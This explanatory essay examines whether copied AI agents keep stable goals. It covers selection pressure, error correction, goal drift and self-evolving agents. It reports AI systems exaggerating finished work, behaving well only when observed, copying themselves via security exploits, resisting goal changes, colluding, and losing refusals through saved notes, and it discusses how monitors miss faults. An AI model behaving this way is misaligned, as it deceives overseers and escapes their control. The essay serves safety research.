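An agent that maximises the first total normally protects its goal, while one that maximises the second would want to switch at once to goals that are easy to satisfy. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on developers building the first kind of agent, or on training happening to produce it. Southan claims only that an AI system can give up its goals without violating means-end rationality, and accepts that the system might keep them for other reasons.

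### When changing a goal pays

Omohundro treated revenge as an odd case. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that bargaining could often give an agent a reason to change its utility function. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They think an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects to do better as judged by its old function, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe.

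An AI system might benefit from changing its own utility function. For example, it might promise Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by giving her the reward. She knows this in advance, so she treats it badly. If it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking the promise would have very low utility, she can trust it, and both may be better off.

A change in an agent's preferences that helps it bargain with strangers can hurt it when it bargains with its own copies. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. Two copies of that agent would get nothing, because both would hold out for $80.

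A series of changes to its goal can also lead an agent to a result it would have rejected at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to give a weight of one half to each product. The numbers that follow are added for illustration. The paperclip maximiser expects 100 paperclips alone and 120 of each product in the alliance, so joining is better by its original function. A stronger system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens the allies with war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 20 of each product, which scores 20 by the shared function. Surrender would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, which scores 150. Both allies surrender, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to eliminate paperclips.

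It could have prevented this by making the first change on the condition that it would reject any later change its original function scored as worse. But the more control the original function keeps, the less reason an ally has to trust the new one.

Miller and colleagues expect the worst results where many AI systems with the same technology compete to survive, a small disadvantage is fatal, and the systems do not coordinate to limit the competition. Suppose each system puts a fraction p of its utility function's weight on influencing others, and a higher p brings in more resources. Each system has to raise p to keep up with its rivals, until p approaches 1 and its original goals have almost no weight. The systems could agree to limit p, but one of them might cheat by making a change that only a particular neighbour can see.

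In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström still says that superintelligent agents would rarely or never change their final goals except in special game-theoretic situations. Copies with a shared utility function have little reason to create such situations for one another, since they aim for the same outcomes. The danger comes from dealings with outsiders. If each of the 1,000 agents bargained with a different supplier and accepted a different change to its goal, every deal might look good by the original function, but the agents would no longer share a goal. The company could forbid them to make such changes separately, but it would lose some deals.

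### An institution made of copies

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could enforce a common goal even if some of its AI systems changed. It assumes that the systems start out basically aligned. Because learning might still alter their values, the institution would give less power to systems with long experience and more to those that had changed little. It could reset systems to a tested state whenever their work allowed, but constant resets would make some jobs impossible, so it would also need to supervise the systems.

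For example, an AI doing research might have to think about a problem for a long time. Copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new idea or design. They might not be able to judge every step, but they could still block anything catastrophic. The institution could also give the same task to several similar systems, in case one drifted at random, and keep retesting their motives. But if the same argument misleads every copy, the supervising copies may approve the researcher's mistake.

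The supervisors also need a shared standard to judge by, because their own understandings of the goal might diverge in a large institution. For a complex goal, *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favors a central interpreter, which could be one or more stored minds that the institution starts afresh to judge a difficult case. The other systems would only need to predict the interpreter's rulings reasonably well and be motivated to follow them. A supervisor can check the predictions by asking the interpreter, and the motive is simpler to test for than loyalty to a complicated set of values. A system that met an unfamiliar case would ask for guidance. If the company's agents disagreed about whether half-finished claims count as output, one ruling would settle the matter for all 1,000.

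This arrangement partly answers Hanson's point about specialists, because the insurance and payroll agents could keep their different skills while both following the interpreter. It also makes the interpreter a single point of failure. The institution could reduce that risk by using several interpreters and resolving their disagreements before the other systems acted.

The interpreter might itself drift as it learned the facts of a case. To detect this, the institution could start many copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they reached the same judgement. It could also show a less informed copy a summary of an experienced copy's reasoning and ask it whether the reasoning broke a rule it had never wanted broken. If some argument kept causing trouble, an institution that was cautious enough could stop its systems from considering that argument, or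 even halt progress in philosophy.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attach two caveats to these methods. First, the methods would suppress not only unwanted drift but also changes of mind that come from learning and reflection, which many people would want to allow. Second, frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if the institution applied them to human minds. AI systems might matter morally too, in which case such an institution could be a moral catastrophe. The three leave that question open, but suggest that it may be possible to design AI systems that this treatment would not harm. They add that the methods need study in any case, because unscrupulous people might use them.

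## The case that selection returns anyway

The company can keep its 1,000 agents identical by resetting and supervising them, but it can't stop a rival from building different ones, and customers will choose between them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this kind of competition puts AI systems in general under natural selection, whatever their makers intend. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the limits of controlling AI, argue that an AI system that maintained itself could never correct all the changes arising in its own parts, and that selection would act on the changes it missed.

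### Hendrycks on competition between developers

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition leads developers to weaken their safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may succeed in building altruistic systems, but he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

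He supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions, but replaces inheritance with "retention", which requires only that each version resemble earlier ones. Fine-tuning an old model satisfies this, as does training a new one from scratch with the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time. Traits can also pass between competitors. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. If one company's agents sell well because they flatter customers, a rival can train its own agents to flatter without seeing the first company's weights. A checksum can't stop a trait from spreading this way, because nobody copies a file.

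Hendrycks expects plenty of variation because armies and firms will adapt general models to their own purposes and give them different limits. One firm might instruct its agents not to break the law, while a less responsible one might instruct them not to get caught. He also thinks variety is useful, because a group of different models usually predicts more accurately than any one of them and a mixed population is less likely to fail all at once. This gives even the company a reason to abandon identical copies, since if all 1,000 agents misread the same clause in an insurance policy, none of them will notice the mistake.

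Some traits that help a system spread, such as accuracy and low cost, are harmless, but others are not. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, at least for a while. Hendrycks also compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a firm's daily operations. If shutting down the second agent would delay everyone's wages, the firm will probably keep it running. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, this is only culling until somebody copies the survivor, but a firm might well copy an agent that had worked for years without trouble.

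Hendrycks expects all this to happen quickly, because the effect of selection depends on the number of generations. The 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example would take 64 years on the company's monthly schedule. Agents that replaced themselves every hour could complete them in 32 days, but only if nobody had to approve each copy.

His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to inspect as it has improved. Engineers could read the rules in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, which supports the first premise. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because a system can be opaque without being selfish.

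### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it could protect people. Biologists explain much of the altruism between relatives with Hamilton's rule, which predicts that a tendency to help others will spread if

**r × b > c**

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same tendency. In a mixed population, exact copies of one system have an r of 1, so selection favours any help that benefits one copy more than it costs another. That fits Shulman's superorganisms. A human has an r of about zero to an AI system, so the same rule gives the system no reason to make sacrifices for people. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another.

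Reciprocity could make AI systems cooperate with people, but only while people had something to offer in return. Selection between groups would help only if groups that included humans did better than groups of AI systems alone. Hendrycks doesn't think greater intelligence would be enough either. Reasoning would have to lead AI systems to moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them.

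He describes an extreme outcome that he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems could edit their own values, those that valued anything besides spreading would lose ground to those that didn't. Fitness convergence resembles the race for influence that Miller and colleagues describe, and it requires intense competition and systems that are free to rewrite themselves. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that people currently domesticate AI systems rather than letting them evolve blindly. They agree, though, that systems competing and reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

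### Hendrycks's counterweights

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable, and proposes several ways to oppose it. One is to train AI systems with better objectives, for example by using a simulated "moral parliament" in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarianism had 40% of the seats and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics had 30% each, no theory could impose its most extreme conclusions alone.

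Objectives can fail because they reward whatever passes the test. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. If agents with a bad trait behave just like the others during testing, the test result doesn't covary with the trait, so the selection term is zero and deleting the agents that fail doesn't make the trait rarer.

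He would therefore add safeguards inside the system, including tools for inspecting the network and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. He is less confident in honesty alone, because an agent that believed its dangerous plan was safe would report it as safe. He also suggests that governments regulate AI and that cooperative AI systems band together against those that exploit others.

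Hendrycks admits that each of these measures has flaws, but hopes that each will catch what the others miss. Three checks that each miss 10% of bad systems would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent. But an agent that could recognise when it was being observed might pass all three, just as a single bug could corrupt all five stored copies of a file.

### Breeders and ecosystems

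Hendrycks treats competition among developers and self-copying by AI systems as parts of the same process. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate them in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026). In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They consider the ecosystem scenario much more dangerous, because even very simple programs that copy themselves have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception. One example is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners.

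The company acts as a breeder, since its agents can't copy themselves. Müller and colleagues think that breeding can also go wrong. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as meat or milk, which don't affect whether the farmer can control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues warn means "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry quotes this warning in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and objects that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming any harder to control. The example shows that ability in one narrow task doesn't give a program the goal of escaping. It is less reassuring about agents that write software and operate computers, because those skills would also help them make unauthorised copies of themselves.

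Developers also have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. But if each of the 1,000 agents does 100 tasks a day, the company can expect a disaster about every ten days.

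Even if a developer selects for docility, the platforms that use its models may select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to attack other systems. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because many people can then copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues compare this to an ecology. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selection by people, as with medieval crops and dogs. Either way, the company's own checksums have no effect on versions that other people run.

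*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by the authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their main recommendation, which is to keep reproduction under complete central human control. The reason given is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 unauthorised copies include 100 that are good at hiding. A search removes 99% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones, leaving 99 and 90. The hidden copies have gone from 1% of the total to 48%, but the total has fallen from 10,000 to 189, so the search was well worth doing. The problem grows only if the survivors can multiply faster than people find them.

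That depends on whether AI systems can copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems exploited security weaknesses to do so. Müller and colleagues say this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution, but could allow a move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

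The two are hard to separate in practice. If an agent asks for more computing power and a program automatically starts another copy, the company wrote the rule but the agent's behaviour triggers it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for deciding when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

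### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks defines selfishness without reference to motives. A lancet liver fluke counts as selfish, though it has no plan, because it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. An obedient AI agent that takes over a clerk's job may also count as selfish, because it spreads at the clerk's expense. The claim that successful AI systems will be selfish is therefore close to true by definition, and much of it would hold even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. To show that successful systems will lie or resist shutdown, Hendrycks needs the further claim that these behaviours lead to more copying.

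They might do so without any hostility. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that evolved deception needs no conscious intention, since a moth doesn't know that the pattern on its wings misleads predators. But he argues that it does require a feedback loop in which successful deceivers leave more descendants. He thinks a deployed language model lacks this loop, because whether it is copied in future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

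Boudry may be right about an ordinary conversation, but the company could create the feedback loop without meaning to. Suppose it copies the agents that customers rate most highly, along with their memory files. If some agents have notes that lead them to exaggerate how much work they have finished, and customers believe them, the notes will spread. This can happen without any agent wanting more copies of itself, so the company would find the problem by checking the agents' reports against the finished work, not by inspecting the agents for hostile motives.

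A hostile motive can also arise without selection. Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone who tried to change its goal, although it has no ancestors or descendants. Hendrycks thinks a highly intelligent system that intended to act selfishly would be especially dangerous because it could anticipate attempts to stop it.

### Landry and Ellen on the limits of correction

Landry and Ellen's argument concerns a hypothetical AI system that would learn continually, obtain its own energy and build its own replacement parts, so that it could survive without people. Ellen, who has published the argument online and credits Landry as his mentor, doesn't expect such a system within the next few years. He uses "code" to mean any stable pattern the system stores, including its software and the physical layout of its circuits.

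One objection to checksums is that errors become harder to define at each higher layer. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the system can correct it by comparing it with a stored copy. At the next layer, a program can produce bad output even though every bit is right. A list of forbidden words won't catch this reliably, since a sentence containing "kill" could be about a film, a legislative bill or a murder. Neural networks add another layer, because an attacker can plant behaviour in the weights that appears only after a particular input, and searching all possible inputs for it is infeasible. Above that are the system's effects on the world through its mines, power stations and factories, where there may be no reference version for comparison.

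Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fully autonomous AI system must keep learning and replacing worn-out parts, so it keeps producing new variants of its code.
2. Some variants help the parts that carry them to last longer or lead the system to make more of them. Those variants become more common.
3. To remain safe for humans, the system must detect and correct every variant whose spread would endanger them.
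4. Variants interact with one another and with their surroundings. The possible interactions multiply so fast that monitoring them all would take more code than the code being monitored.
5. The system can't fully predict how changing code will behave in an unpredictable world. It discovers some effects only after they have happened, by which time the variant may have spread.
6. The monitor consists of code and hardware too, so it needs a monitor of its own, and so on without end.
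7. Some dangerous variants therefore escape correction. Artificial hardware can survive conditions that people can't, so these variants eventually make the world uninhabitable for humans.

The fourth premise is right that interactions multiply. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs and vastly more groups of three or more. But a monitor doesn't need to model every interaction to forbid one kind of action. The company can require its approval for every new copy, whatever the agents are thinking or saying to one another. The sixth premise is also weaker than it seems, because a monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches, and several independent monitors can check one another without requiring an endless series of monitors, although some chance of failure will remain.

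### The replies

One reader in the online discussion suggested giving the system a fixed core that would hold its goals, store itself redundantly and direct other machines that were free to learn and change. The core could give any successor it built the same protection. Ellen answers that comparing bits with a reference won't show whether a network will behave safely in a new situation. The reader is right about storage, since the voting and checksums described earlier could keep the core's file intact for a very long time. But whether a fixed core could recognise new dangers remains an open question. Ellen thinks that rules strict enough to guarantee safety would leave a system too rigid to survive alone. The reader asked where that limit lies, since a trade-off may exist without mattering in practice, and Ellen gives no measure of it.

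In another exchange, a reader asked how a single AI system with no rivals could evolve if selection needs a population in which some members lose out. Ellen replied that the system's own parts are the population, because they vary and wear out, and the system makes more of some than of others. This is a fair answer but an incomplete one. When a machine makes every part from one central blueprint, a change in a particular part isn't inherited, just as a copy that refuses deletion leaves no descendants in Shulman's scheme. The change must get back into the blueprint, perhaps because the system studies which parts worked best and revises the design. Even then, selection for better pumps or processors need not alter the system's goals.

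Readers also suggested that a well-designed system could update its beliefs while keeping its priorities. One argued that if no goal except survival could last, the conclusion would apply to far more than AI safety. Ellen does believe something close to that, because he thinks code implementing any other goal will eventually lose out to variants that are better at maintaining themselves. This would follow if such variants kept appearing, escaped correction and had an advantage, but their possibility alone isn't enough.

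Ellen argues that an advantage is almost inevitable, since denying evolution means assuming that not one of quadrillions of variants is ever fitter than the rest. If each of N variants has an independent probability q of being fitter, the chance that none is fitter is

**(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN)**

With a quadrillion variants and a q of one in a trillion, this is e^(−1000), effectively zero. But N should include only variants that pass to later copies and escape correction. For accidental changes to the company's weights files, the checksum keeps that number close to zero. The argument is stronger at layers where nobody can write such a check, though even there chance would eliminate most variants with a slight advantage.

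Ellen also criticises Yudkowsky for assuming a constant advantage of 3%. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria but two cause serious disease, so the gene's value depends on the person's other copy of the gene and the local risk of malaria. A calculation with a fixed advantage can therefore miss a variant that matters only in rare circumstances. But if changing circumstances keep reversing the advantage, selection can't steadily build up a complex trait.

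Another reader thought the process might be too weak to notice before the Sun dies. Ellen expects it to take at most hundreds of years, because digital code spreads without waiting for new hardware and a learning system doesn't depend on random mutations. He admits he can't calculate the rate. He supports the estimate partly by extending a thousand-year trend in energy use, which would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. This shows that the growth can't continue that long, but it isn't evidence of how fast an AI system would evolve.

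### What the error-correction argument needs

Landry and Ellen show that correcting one layer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. Perfectly copied weights can produce a harmful action, and an agent that behaves well alone can cause trouble in combination with others. But selection can turn such faults into a lasting trend only if they are inherited and raise fitness. Some possible changes among the company's agents show the difference between a fault and one that selection would spread.

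| Change in one agent | Do new copies inherit it? | Does it lead to more copies? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in its weights | No, the checksum rejects the file | No | The change disappears |
| A mistaken belief about a customer, erased at the next reset | No | Perhaps, but its copies start without it | It may do harm before it disappears |
| A wrong date in a memory file that the company copies | Yes | No | It may persist or vanish by chance |
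| A note in the same file that speeds up claims by skipping fraud checks | Yes | Yes, if the company copies the fastest agents | It spreads |

Only the last case involves selection for the change. The company could stop it by no longer copying memory files, or by counting missed fraud when it ranks its agents, without having to predict every consequence of every note. Landry and Ellen's argument is stronger for a fully autonomous system than for the 1,000 agents, because such a system would have no company to make that correction. Even then, their conclusion about human extinction holds only if the fitter variants are the ones that harm people. Some improvements, such as a part that wastes less energy, might make the system both fitter and safer.

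## Whether an unchanged file keeps unchanged values

Copies with identical weights can still diverge through what they learn. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that error correction does not prevent this, because a program that runs correctly can still change its goals. An agent that processes insurance claims, for example, has to learn new rules, new kinds of fraud and which shortcuts work. If its goals are not separate from that knowledge, learning might change them. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes could be extremely rare, but find it hard to be confident of that.

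### A separate file for values

When a reader raised the case of an agent that keeps its goals in a separate file, Finnveden agreed that protecting the file with error correction would be enough to keep the goals stable, and that the resets and supervision described earlier would be mostly unnecessary. But he had mainly been imagining agents whose goals are spread through the rest of their thinking, as people's seem to be.

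People may be a poor guide to how often an AI agent's values would change while its file stayed the same. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped our ancestors to reproduce. A developer who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could avoid some of these causes, for example by building an agent whose priorities don't change with age.

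Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values can't be separated. His main reason is the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent that had to work out every consequence before consulting its values would never act. Animals avoid this because their values guide what they notice. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it may be poisonous. Heylighen thinks language models do something similar, because they learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and these reflect both the knowledge and the morals of the people who wrote the training texts.

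An agent needs shortcuts, but it can also have a separate goal. A chess program has a fixed rule for what counts as winning, but it can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games, so in the middle of a game it relies on estimates of which positions are promising. If those estimates became corrupted, it might throw away its queen even though its definition of winning was intact. Similarly, a protected values file would preserve the standard for judging an agent's actions, but the agent would usually act on learned estimates of what met that standard. The file would still be valuable, because the agent could use it to correct the estimates whenever it found out how its decisions had turned out.

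The agent also has to interpret the file, and the concepts it uses may change. *AGI and Lock-in* relates this to what Peter de Blanc in 2011 called an ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a new model of the world and its old goal is no longer well defined. Suppose the file says that as many of a hospital's patients as possible should recover, and the agent's first model of health has only two states, ill and well. It later learns a better model that scores health from 0 to 100. One treatment would bring 90 patients to a score of 60, and another would bring 50 patients to a score of 90 and leave the rest ill. A copy that counts anyone above 50 as recovered prefers the first treatment, while a copy that draws the line at 80 prefers the second. Their files have the same checksum, and neither copy has misread its file.

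The company's language models have no values file, so the company has to find out how much their behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. Heylighen's own account suggests it could change a good deal. He observes that a model's answers to different prompts can seem to imply inconsistent values, because each answer depends on the whole preceding conversation.

### Random choices

Four things can make copies with the same starting weights behave differently.

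| What differs | Does a checksum on the weights detect it? | Does a reset remove it? | Do later copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random choice or a computing fault | No | Yes | Only if its effects get into a saved file |
| The text in the agent's context | No | Yes, if the new copy starts with an empty context | Only if the company passes the text on |
| Notes, instructions or tools that the agent has saved | No | Only if the reset covers those files too | Yes, if the company copies those files |
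| Updates to the weights | Yes, if the company compares them with the original | Yes | Yes, if the company copies the updated weights |

Two copies can diverge even when they receive the same text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can set it to always pick the most likely token, but rounding may still cause differences. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that run language models don't always add numbers in the same order, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. If two copies had a 99.9% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they would have about a 37% chance of still matching after 1,000 tokens.

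Most of these differences affect only the wording, but they matter more when an agent saves what it has learned. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *SEABench* that the same task may lead an agent to save one lesson in one run, a different lesson in another and nothing in a third. The company can then copy a variant that arose by chance. Running the same calculation on several machines would catch a hardware fault only if the operator also fixed the random choices, so that healthy machines gave the same answer.

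### Different histories

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language model agents keep to a goal during a long task by having them manage a simulated share portfolio. Each agent was told either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score compared each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal without pressure, and 60% with it, would score 0.2.

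All four models drifted to some extent. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and were much lower when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar simulation for 30 steps and found almost no drift in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models from 2025, though the older GPT-4o-mini did drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and asked them to continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1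 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

A third test used one model throughout. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, although the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

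The researchers set these goals through instructions, so the results don't show that a model's deeper values changed. A model may always have tended to continue whatever pattern it finds in its context, and a different history brings that tendency out. The results also depend on the task. When Menon and colleagues had agents rank patients in an emergency department, most of the models that took over a drifted history recovered fully. Still, the company should be careful about giving a faulty agent's log to its replacement so that the work can continue, because this may pass on the fault as well.

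Agents can also change their behaviour because their experience rewards it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for solving a problem with the tool and 0.2 for solving it without the tool. A right answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers then had the model work through some easy problems, kept the results in its context and tested it on hard ones, all without changing its weights. One trained version used the tool on 57.3% of the hard problems when it had seen no easy ones, and on 17.2% after five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

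This looks more like a mistake than a new goal. Using the tool deducts an extra 0.5 points, so it is worth using on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the drop in tool use explains the whole loss of accuracy, each omitted use lowered that chance by about 35 percentage points. The model was scoring lower by the experiment's measure, probably because it had generalised too far from easy problems. The company would still want to correct the fault, but could do so with better information about when the tool helps.

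Han and colleagues also had eight agents, all running Qwen3-8B, play a game in which each agent chose whether to collude. In one version, colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if at least four agents took part and by 0.8 if fewer did, while everyone else's capital stayed the same. Training against collusion reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcomes. Over three rounds, collusion became more common when two or four colluders were enough to succeed, but declined, often almost to zero, when six or eight were needed.

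Chance could lead two groups of agents with the same weights and instructions to settle into opposite habits. If eight agents each decide independently whether to collude, at the initial rate of 35.7%, at least four collude in about 31% of groups. Those groups see collusion succeed in the first round, and the rest see it fail. In one run that Han and colleagues describe, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Training held up better in a bargaining game. Over six rounds, trained agents seldom departed from their assigned roles, while the untrained model did so increasingly often.

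### Notes, instructions and tools that agents save

Starting a copy with an empty context removes all the effects of its history, but many agents now save notes for later use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this but only 54.4% with its notes in the context, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, was the same in both tests. The first test included no notes, so part of the drop in refusals may have come from having a lot of extra technical text in the context rather than from the notes' content.

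In other cases, the content clearly matters. Shao and colleagues describe a customer service agent whose records show that refunds lead to good ratings, so it starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them. They wrote 40 cases in which a record of past successes pointed towards an action that was bad for the user or the business. They report that leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the bad action in more than 60% of cases, though GPT-5 did so least often.

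Das and colleagues tested newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The weights stayed fixed, but some agents could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after each task. The early tasks were ordinary requests that put some pressure on the agents to be quick or thorough. The researchers then stopped all updating and gave both groups further tasks that they could complete safely. Each group made 3,435 attempts. The agents that had updated themselves failed a safety test 1,105 times (32%), and the others failed 833 times (24%).

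Both percentages come from an automated search for tasks that would make the self-updating agents fail, so neither is a normal failure rate. The search also produced a final set of 720 tests, in which the self-updating agents failed 316 times and the others never failed. Because the researchers were searching for pairs in which only the self-updating agent failed, the 32% and 24% are better evidence of how much the updates mattered.

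Some of the faults came from tools. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked to, rather than by default. Any agent that used the tool later would repeat the mistake, even if it had never seen the original task. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool.

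These updates could spread because they also made the agents more useful. In the final set of tests, the self-updating agents completed 47.2% of tasks and the others 35.7%. If the company started with equal numbers of each and made new copies, including their saved files, in proportion to the tasks completed, the self-updating agents would make up about 57% of the population after one round. Their unsafe habits would spread with them. The company could compare the saved files with their original versions, but every agent that had learned anything would fail the check.

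Restoring only some of an agent's files may not restore its original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment on an agent whose self-description told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The experimenters replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. They then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent remained quicker to act than it had been at the start, and its answers no longer matched its description well, even though a checksum would have shown that the description was identical to the original.

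An agent may also lose a rule without anyone deciding to remove it. When a conversation gets too long, the software running the agent often replaces the older parts with a summary. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that these summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue its task and omit standing rules. Agents that had reliably obeyed a rule while it was visible then broke it. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for basic safety norms, presumably because the models had already learned the norms in training. A company policy, such as requiring two people to approve any large claim, might exist only in the context. Chen's remedy is to exclude the rules from summarisation and keep their exact wording. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests, although Chen also reports cases where it fails. Exact copying works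 well here because the company knows which words it wants to keep and can check that they are there.

Agents can keep their own notes without passing them on. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, each agent can edit its own copy of a shared role description, but new agents start from the shared version, which only a human can change. An agent's private preferences and tools also stay with that agent. As in Shulman's scheme, the changes an agent makes while running are lost when it stops unless a person adopts them.

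The company would still need a way to detect drift in agents whose files are supposed to change. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation, gives each agent a fixed initial profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile that the agent can edit. The simulation saves the current profile at regular intervals, so researchers can see how far it has moved from the initial one. But an agent's behaviour can change even if its profile stays the same.

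*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test that uses an agent's answers instead of its file. The operator asks a fixed set of questions, computes a hash from the answers and counts how many bits differ from the hash of the original answers. The hash must give similar results for similar text. A standard cryptographic hash would not work, because changing a single word changes about half of the bits. Even with a suitable hash, the test might raise a false alarm when an agent expresses the same view in new words, or miss a change in an agent that gives the usual answers but acts differently at work.

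### Weights that change during use

Some AI systems continue to train on their own work, which changes their weights. Shao and colleagues studied a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps with requests for harmful help. The share of safe responses gradually declined. They also tested an agent that had taught itself to operate a computer by practising on its failures. Before the training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

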